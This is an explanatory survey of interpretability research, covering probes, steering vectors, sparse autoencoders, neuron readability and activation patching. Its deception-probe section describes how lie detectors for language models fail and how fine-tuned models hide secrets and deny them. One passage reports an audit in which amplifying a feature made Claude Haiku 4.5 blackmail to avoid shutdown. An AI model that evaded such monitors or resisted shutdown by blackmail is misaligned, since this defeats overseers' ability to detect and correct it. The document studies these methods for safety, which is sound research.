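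In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry used the same kind of experiment to revisit attention. Averaging the weights of all heads is known to be unreliable, so they learned how much to rely on each head by finding the combination that best predicted the effects of deleting text. The resulting scores performed as well as those from methods that rely on many deletions, with much less computation per answer. Attention weights can therefore support good attributions, but only after someone has tested them against interventions.

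All these methods measure how much each part of the input influenced the output, which users can easily confuse with how well that part supports the output. A model that learned the capital of France in training may answer "Paris" whether or not a document mentions it, so a sentence that confirms the answer can get a score near zero. A sentence can also get a high score because it led the model to an answer that the sentence doesn't justify.

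## What information do a network's layers contain?

Attribution scores for input words cannot show whether a model has inferred something missing from the input, such as which state Dallas is in. Researchers can look for that information by training a probe on the model's activations. Probes take little compute to train, and researchers have built them for properties ranging from parts of speech to lying. Researchers need several further tests to determine what a successful probe reveals about the network.

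### Building a linear probe

To build a probe that detects whether a prompt names a city in Texas, a researcher takes each prompt's residual stream vector h at one layer and token and labels it "yes" or "no". The researcher then fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the formula below gives high probabilities for the "yes" vectors and low ones for the rest, and tests the probe on cities left out of the fit.

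p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The product w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The probe predicts yes when p is above 0.5, which happens when w · h is greater than −b, so b sets the threshold. In a layer with only two activations, for example, the fit might give w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For a prompt with activations (1, 0.5), w · h + b is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so p = 0.73 and the prediction is yes. For a prompt with activations (0.5, 1), it is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so p = 0.38 and the prediction is no.

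A linear probe's weight vector w is a direction in the activations, and the probability the probe outputs depends only on the component of the activation vector h along w. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, which lets it detect patterns that no single direction captures. With either kind of probe, the researcher has to choose the property in advance and supply labels, whereas sparse autoencoders search for features without labels.

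### When the probe does the work

If a layer's activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe can learn almost any task from them, much as it could from the text itself. Its accuracy then shows what the probe can learn rather than what the network has computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. It compares a real task, labelling words with 45 parts of speech, with a *control task* in which each word in the vocabulary is given a random label. A word keeps its label wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

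They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model of the time:

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly anything. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that each word's identity is easier to read there.

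*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible strategy is to memorise each word's label. Selectivity therefore guards against only one shortcut, memorising words.

### Information that the network ignores

A network may also carry information that has no effect on its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this by deleting the information and watching what happened. They trained a linear probe for a property, then removed the probe's direction from every activation vector:

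h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] × w

In the two-activation example, (1, 0.5) becomes (0.4, 0.8), and w · h′ is 0. The probe now gives every prompt the same answer, but another direction may carry the same information. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

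They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a transformer that predicts words in a sentence. When BERT could see the words, it reproduced 94% of them. Removing the directions that carried coarse part-of-speech information cut this to 62%, while removing random directions cut it only to 90%, so BERT was using something in the part-of-speech directions. A probe could also find the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties they studied, a probe's accuracy had no detectable relation to how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

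The results were similar when BERT predicted hidden words, the task it was trained on. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while removing phrase ends lowered it by less than two points. However, the method removes only what a linear probe can find, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The method also becomes uninformative when a property occupies many directions. To erase grammatical relations between words, they had to remove 738 directions, and removing 738 random ones was almost as destructive.

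### A board inside a network trained on lists of moves

Researchers can show that a network needs certain information by deleting it, but changing the information and correctly predicting the new output is stronger evidence. The best-known example comes from the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every legal move traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

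In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games of Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation could not explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move (a quarter of all possible games), still had an error rate of only 0.02% on ordinary games.

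Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, not much better than probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network, so the probes could not have been working out the board on their own. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed from, say, white to black. The network's predictions then largely matched the legal moves on the altered board.

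Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. They found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed direction represents "black". When linear probes were trained to predict "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

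This also made the intervention much simpler. Instead of making many small adjustments, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream at each layer. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. In the two-activation example, adding 0.2 × (2, −1) to (0.5, 1) necessarily raises the probe's probability, from 0.38 to 0.62, because the addition is along the probe's own direction. The change in the network's predictions is evidence because nobody had trained them to agree with the probe.

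*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, also learned the board layout from moves. However, the board does not fully explain how the original network plays. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves before the layer where the complete board appeared. It may be able to use simpler rules when few empty squares are left.

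### Steering with the same direction

Researchers call a direction that they add to activations to change behaviour a *steering vector*. For language models, they usually calculate it from pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the desired trait and one not:

v = average of [h(desired answer) − h(undesired answer)]

h′ = h + λv

If a probe has found the direction a model uses for honesty, adding that direction should make the model more honest. The number λ sets the strength of the addition, and a negative value pushes the model away from the trait.

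In practice the effect is uneven. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and behaviours. They varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steadily the model's preference for the desired option rose. For several traits, the preference moved the wrong way on nearly half of the questions. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was option A or B, even though the data used to calculate the vectors had equal numbers of each.

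Tan and colleagues then added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that had worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less strongly on average, especially in one of the two models. They transferred best between prompts that already produced similar behaviour. This is a problem because people most want steering vectors for behaviour that a model does not normally show.

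Later work partly explains the failures. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the main cause is that the differences between paired answers point in inconsistent directions, so their average represents few of them well. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared the length of the steering vector with the spread of activations among answers of the same kind:

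signal-to-noise ratio = |v|² / (variance of desired answers + variance of undesired answers)

Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked, so it can give developers a rough warning that a vector may work poorly before they try it. But the tests covered only multiple-choice questions and did not measure whether steering harmed the model's writing.

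### What a probing result supports

If a linear probe does well on held-out data, a weighted sum of that layer's activations can recover the labels for inputs like those in the test. If the same kind of probe does much worse on an untrained network or a control task, most of the original probe's accuracy comes from what the network learned rather than from the probe itself. Neither result shows that the network uses the information. That claim is supported only if removing the probe's direction from the activations harms performance more than removing random directions does, or if changing the activations along that direction alters the output as predicted.

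A failed probe supports even less. The black-and-white probes failed on a network that tracked the board almost perfectly.

A probe's high accuracy also cannot show that the direction it finds represents the property named in the labels, because something else may have accompanied that property in the training data. Researchers can check this in Othello because they can compute the true board for any list of moves. Few properties of language can be checked this way, and deception is one of the hardest to check.

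### Probes for deception

A probe can score perfectly and still be detecting the wrong thing. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's honest and false answers about geography. The probe's scores perfectly separated honest from false answers about science and history, and every other pairing of training and test subjects gave the same result. But each subject had only 12 facts, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template used to produce the lies.

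Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to prevent this by keeping the wording constant. They placed the same true statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then trained a probe to use the activations on each statement to identify which instruction preceded it. A new reply's score is the average over its tokens, and the threshold is meant to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot replies. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies.

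Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive replies caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

Probes also transfer unevenly to other kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on the role-playing data and tested it on three other datasets. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about deliberately poor performance. Probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the information was present.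 The first probe had learned a direction fitted to its own training data.

All of these tests used prompts to make models lie. Safety researchers worry more about models that have acquired something to hide during training, so Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to have secrets. One treats every user as female and acknowledges this in its chain of thought, but denies it when asked. The 2025 type of probe scored a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on the fine-tuned models, which is close to guessing. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but its threshold no longer separated the two.

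A different probe, which reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?", reached 0.65. A second language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, although the team had kept only examples where the chain of thought revealed the secret. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but could contribute to a wider audit.

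von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what such probes detect instead of lies. They asked models factual questions in two ways, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the instructions also differed, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. When the researchers placed both answers after the same role instruction, the 2025 probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

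Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement as a lie even when the model is playing a role, because the user reads the same falsehood either way. One could defend the probes by reserving "lie" for statements meant to deceive, in which case a probe might be right not to flag role-play.

That defence does not cover a second test, which asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", used the wrong brackets, while the false one, "[11]", used the right ones. The 2025 probe scored 0.170, so it usually rated the false answer as more honest. Nearly all the other probes also did worse than guessing. The probes had apparently learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions, which usually accompanied honesty in their training data.

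Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that obeying no longer always meant telling the truth. The probe scored 0.976 on the role-playing test with shared instructions. This is encouraging, but other confusions probably remain. On one newer model, the "did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for specific confusions but scored only 0.171 on role-playing.

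Better data may not be enough if researchers cannot tell which replies are lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. On lies about whether a model knew the answers to hazardous questions, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself worked. But when Cooney and colleagues had another model check a related part of the benchmark, that model's judgments conflicted with the answer key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies.

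### Where a probe's direction comes from

Researchers can also find out what a probe detects by tracing its score back to earlier layers. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* for probes of toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small language models. They used a replacement model like the one in the Dallas study, but traced the features that raised the probe's score rather than the next word's probability.

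The probes often relied on features narrower than their names suggest. Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one for insults about intelligence and one for swear words and slurs. For truthfulness, the most informative feature responded to the names of cities and countries, and the dataset was full of false statements about places. A feature common in the reasoning prompts responded to questions offering two options and never appeared in prompts that required only recall. A reasoning probe that relies on this feature could be detecting the form of the question rather than reasoning.

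Palit and colleagues also tested the effect of removing features. In the larger model, removing those that contributed only to the toxicity score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most probable next word. Removing those that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and barely affected the toxicity score. The researchers conclude that a model represents a concept and produces its output through separable mechanisms. This result partly follows from their method, because they chose each group of features for its absence from the other trace. Removing the features shared by both traces lowered the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed the next word in 38% of cases. For truthfulness, removing the shared features changed the next word in 67% of cases.

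## What are the parts that a network's internal states are made of?

A probe finds only the property that its builder chose to look for. Listing everything a layer represents requires some way of dividing its activations into parts. Individual neurons, the natural first choice, may not separate what the layer represents, because one neuron can respond to several kinds of thing. Sharkey and colleagues cite many studies that found such *polysemantic* neurons in both brains and artificial networks. Olah and colleagues described the best-known example, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

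A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features, even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). The directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this among three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Rotating the axes would separate these features, but superposition is harder to undo.

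### Superposition

Suppose a network must store three features in two dimensions. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations are the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, as a linear probe does, and sets negative results to zero.

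| Active features | Activations | Products with A, B, C | After cutting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly. If two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out. Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active on about 2.9% of inputs and two or more on only 0.03%, so the network gains a third feature and rarely makes an error.

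Anthropic (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can learn during training to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. When features were active most of the time, the networks kept only as many as they had dimensions. When features were rare, the networks stored more of them, with their directions arranged in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. The experiment did not measure how much superposition there is in large language models.

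### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer's activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, it may be possible to recover the list. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to do this. It has an encoder, which turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Df + b

Here E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. Each column of D is a direction of length 1, and together the columns form the *dictionary*. The number fᵢ is the strength with which item i is active. Training adjusts all the constants to minimise

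loss = |h − ĥ|² + β × (f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity, so most items stay at zero on any one input. In the triangle example, a successful SAE would turn two activations into three items, one per feature. Researchers then name each item by reading the texts that activate it most. They usually call the items "features" too, which assumes that the network uses them.

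Reducing one term can increase the other. Suppose the activations consist of a single dictionary direction at strength 1. If the SAE gives that direction strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + βf, which is lowest at f = 1 − β/2. The SAE would therefore assign a strength of 0.9 instead of 1 when β is 0.2, and 0 when β is 2. When β is 0, nothing favors sparsity, so a big enough SAE could reconstruct the activations perfectly by copying every neuron, without explaining anything.

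Several variants avoid the shrinkage. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active items, while a JumpReLU SAE sets an item's activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Transcoders, a related design, approximate what an MLP layer computes instead of rewriting its activations, which makes them better suited to tracing computation.

### Anthropic's dictionaries, 2023 and 2024

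In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Anthropic focused on a dictionary of 4,096 items, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A rater scored neurons and items on a 14-point scale for how clear and consistent their meaning was. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it, and the median item scored 12.

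*Scaling Monosemanticity* followed in May 2024, with dictionaries of up to 34 million items for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One item responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the team held this item's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other items responded to deception, flattery and insecure code, which suggested a way to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour without specifying in advance what to look for.

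The same study showed that the dictionary was incomplete. Claude could name all the London boroughs, but the team found items for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the dictionary's 34 million items also never became active in a large sample of text.

### What the reconstruction loses

Researchers can test an SAE's errors by running the model with one layer's activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. Many papers report the result as "loss recovered", which compares the damage with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero. Suppose the model's loss is 2, rises to 3 with the SAE in place, and rises to 13 with the layer zeroed. The SAE has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, even though a model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2.

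Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed a more revealing measure, the amount of training compute that would produce a model as weak as the damaged one. The best result he knew of came from a 16-million-item SAE for GPT-4, which left the model about as good as one trained with a tenth of the compute. He guessed that most SAEs did no better than this and that some fell to a hundredth or below. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, and following a computation through the model requires several SAEs. Leo Gao, who led the work on the GPT-4 SAE, broadly agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also accepted the problem, but noted that the conversion to compute is hard to do well and thought SAEs could still be useful.

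An SAE can therefore miss much of the information in a model's internal states even when each of its items looks excellent on its own. Failing to find an item for deception doesn't show that the model has no representation of it, because that information may lie in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### Dictionaries that could have been otherwise

Items in an SAE's dictionary often split when the dictionary is made larger. If the SAE had recovered a list that the network really uses, a larger dictionary should only add missing items. Anthropic's 512-item dictionary for the one-layer model had one item for base64. The 4,096-item dictionary had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64 and base64 that encodes ordinary text. All of these categories are sensible, and the method doesn't determine which dictionary size is right.

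*Feature absorption* is more troublesome. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes an item that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short", because a separate item for "short" had absorbed the S direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If "starts with S" and whatever else is distinctive about "short" are two directions at right angles, using both at strength 1 adds a penalty of 2β. One item pointing halfway between them produces the same activations at strength 1.41, with a penalty of only 1.41β. The general item therefore has exceptions that a user would not expect from its name, which is a serious fault in a detector. Matryoshka SAEs, which contain smaller dictionaries that must each work alone, reduce absorption but reconstruct the activations slightly less well.

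An SAE's dictionary also depends on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,072 items on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, varying only those weights, and found that the runs shared about 30% of their items. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers whose own weights were random. In automated tests, the resulting items scored about as high for interpretability as those from trained models. A random network's activations still carry information about the input word, so an SAE can find a readable item for that word even if the network has learned nothing. As with the bird outlines in saliency maps, readability alone is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

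Bushnaq also doubts that a single correct dictionary exists. He imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions are attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, so they read the elephant direction. Others read the "furry" direction, for example to infer that an animal may cause trouble for a person with allergies. A dictionary of animals breaks the second kind of circuit into many small connections, and a dictionary of attributes does the same to the first. Combining the two dictionaries does not help, because each already accounts for the whole activation vector. One commenter objected that the attributes are the real units, since no animal can be represented apart from them. Bushnaq replied that a description in attributes alone would still hide the circuits that deal with elephants. He proposes finding the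 circuits first and inferring the features from what those circuits read and write.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Three studies published in early 2025 suggested that SAEs usually did not work better than the alternatives on practical tasks. If they had, these defects would not matter much.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did this almost perfectly. Probes restricted to a few SAE features did worse, and SAEs trained on chat data closed only about half the gap. In March 2025 the team said it would give SAE research lower priority, and in December *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

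Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions that might favour SAEs, such as scarce data, noisy labels and shifts between training and test examples. SAE-based probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets among the 113 tested. But when researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, including SAE-based probes among the options gave no consistent advantage.

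*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested concept detection and steering on two Gemma models. Detecting a concept from the difference between average activations with and without it achieved a mean AUROC of 0.942. SAE items chosen by their published labels achieved 0.695, but this rose to 0.917 when the researchers chose the items using labelled examples instead. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on a scale from 0 to 2, while SAEs scored 0.165.

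The rise from 0.695 to 0.917 indicates that much of the problem was caused by the labels rather than the directions. Arad and colleagues (2025) similarly found that many items respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. Excluding those items made SAE steering two to three times as effective, close to methods trained on labelled data.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that dictionary items that look alike can have different effects. When asked the colour of grass, a model activated two items whose top examples and favoured words were all about green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second item fed into items for colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about green's code in web design. The researchers then gave a language model ten deliberately hard groups of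 similar-looking items and asked it to rank the items in each group by how likely they were to affect a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from top examples alone, the usual basis for naming items, which is only slightly better than guessing. Adding the favoured words and downstream connections improved the score to 0.355.

### What SAEs are still good for

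In all three comparisons, the researcher had a known concept and labelled examples of it, which is the situation probes are designed for. SAEs are easier to defend when nobody knows what to look for, as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng et al., 2025) argues. Although disappointed with SAEs, the DeepMind team found them fairly useful for spotting spurious patterns in its own datasets.

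Anthropic was still using learned dictionaries for audits in 2026. In one audit, its researchers had several candidate dictionary items related to desperation and a test scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognised the test and refused to take part. Only one item had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of talking about it, and it was the only candidate that made the model resort to blackmail when amplified. The dictionary supplied the candidates, and the researchers found the one that caused blackmail by amplifying them. The defects above do not rule out this modest use, because a candidate can be useful even if the dictionary it comes from is neither complete nor unique.

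### The case that neurons were readable all along

Researchers developed SAEs because they had concluded that neurons could not be interpreted directly. Cammarata, who had helped establish that view, withdrew it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood individually.

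The Goodfire researcher and Chris Olah had published a circuit from an image model in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it from the combination. On re-examination, he found that no later neuron uses the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the required structure. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain.

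The last layer of the same classifier, InceptionV1, had seemed hopeless to interpret because almost none of its neurons were readable. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a large network had one for each, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things, as superposition would predict. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises two further findings from the essay: layers restricted to very few neurons stayed readable, and SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons.

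For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron twice, because its activation can be positive or negative and the two signs, or *poles*, may do different jobs. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

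He explains most of the remaining mixtures by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron picks up new triggers during training that are related to its earlier ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its triggers look arbitrary if you examine the neuron only at the end of training.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a switched-off neuron's activations with ones simulated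 from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage, though only where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers still found some neurons to be genuinely polysemantic.

Support also came from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron would look polysemantic. They found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

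### The replies, and a test

Cammarata's essay is informal, and he calls it a working hypothesis. His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools and benefits if networks look understandable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this work. But this commercial interest does not clearly favour neurons over SAEs, since Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* had earlier introduced Goodfire's founder as someone whose team had disentangled superposition.

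Several researchers were unimpressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because naming what a neuron responds to is a small part of explaining how a model reaches its answers. Cammarata concedes that his findings are not a full solution and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

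The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), concerns sparsity. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The study did not check this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used. These results suggest that a full account of even one token would be enormous, but they do not show that the neurons are hard to name.

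The 90% figure also depends on judgment. Cammarata says it varies with how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict rater might count as three jobs. The remainder is also sizable. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 MLP neurons, so 2–4% of its poles is roughly 65,000 to 130,000. All those neurons write to a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, which has room for at most 5,120 directions at right angles to one another. Their outputs must therefore overlap, even if every neuron has a single job. Cammarata may be right about neurons, but people who study the residual stream still need probes or dictionaries.

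inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim. To be informative, it would have to apply the same procedure to random directions and SAE items, since a generous labeller may find one main job almost anywhere. It should also weight activations by their effect on the output, so that neither side can win by choosing a threshold.

Retraining could settle why features share a neuron, which labelling alone would not. If a network puts unrelated features in the same neuron only because they rarely occur together, many pairings would work equally well, and a second network with different random starting weights should end up with different ones. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, start from a similar idea, that networks may hold the same features in different superposition arrangements. If neurons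 instead develop secondary jobs related to their main one, similar groupings should recur across networks. To test this, researchers could train several language models that differ only in their starting weights, match neurons by their main job, and have judges compare the secondary jobs without knowing which neurons were matched. They would also need to search for properties that no single neuron represents but that later layers read from a combination of neurons and use. Cammarata could not find one in InceptionV1. If such combinations are common, understanding individual neurons will not be enough to explain the model.

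## By what steps does a network compute its answer?

To find out which neurons or features produced a particular answer, and in what order, researchers change activations inside the model and measure the effect on the output. A list of what each neuron or feature responds to does not provide this information.

### Activation patching

A standard test is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task *indirect object identification*. They usually measure success by the *logit difference*, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts scores into probabilities.

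*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. The clean run here uses the prompt above. The corrupted run uses the same prompt with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, which makes "John" the right answer. The researcher repeats the corrupted run, but overwrites one part of it, such as the output of one attention head, with its value from the clean run. The effect on the logit difference gives a score:

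score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching. The score is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so restoring this one head recovers half of what the corruption changed.

Scores for different heads need not add up to 1. If either of two heads can supply the name alone, restoring either one gives a score of 1, but if the model needs both, restoring just one gives 0. Researchers can tell these cases apart by also patching from the corrupted run into the clean one. Results also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. Both prompts here mention two people and a store, so patching between them cannot show which components recognise that the next word should be a name.

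### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used interventions of this kind to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs the task. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes two of the classes. "S-inhibition" heads suppress the subject's name, which is the wrong answer, and "name-mover" heads supply the right one. Backup name-movers do little until someone disables the main ones.

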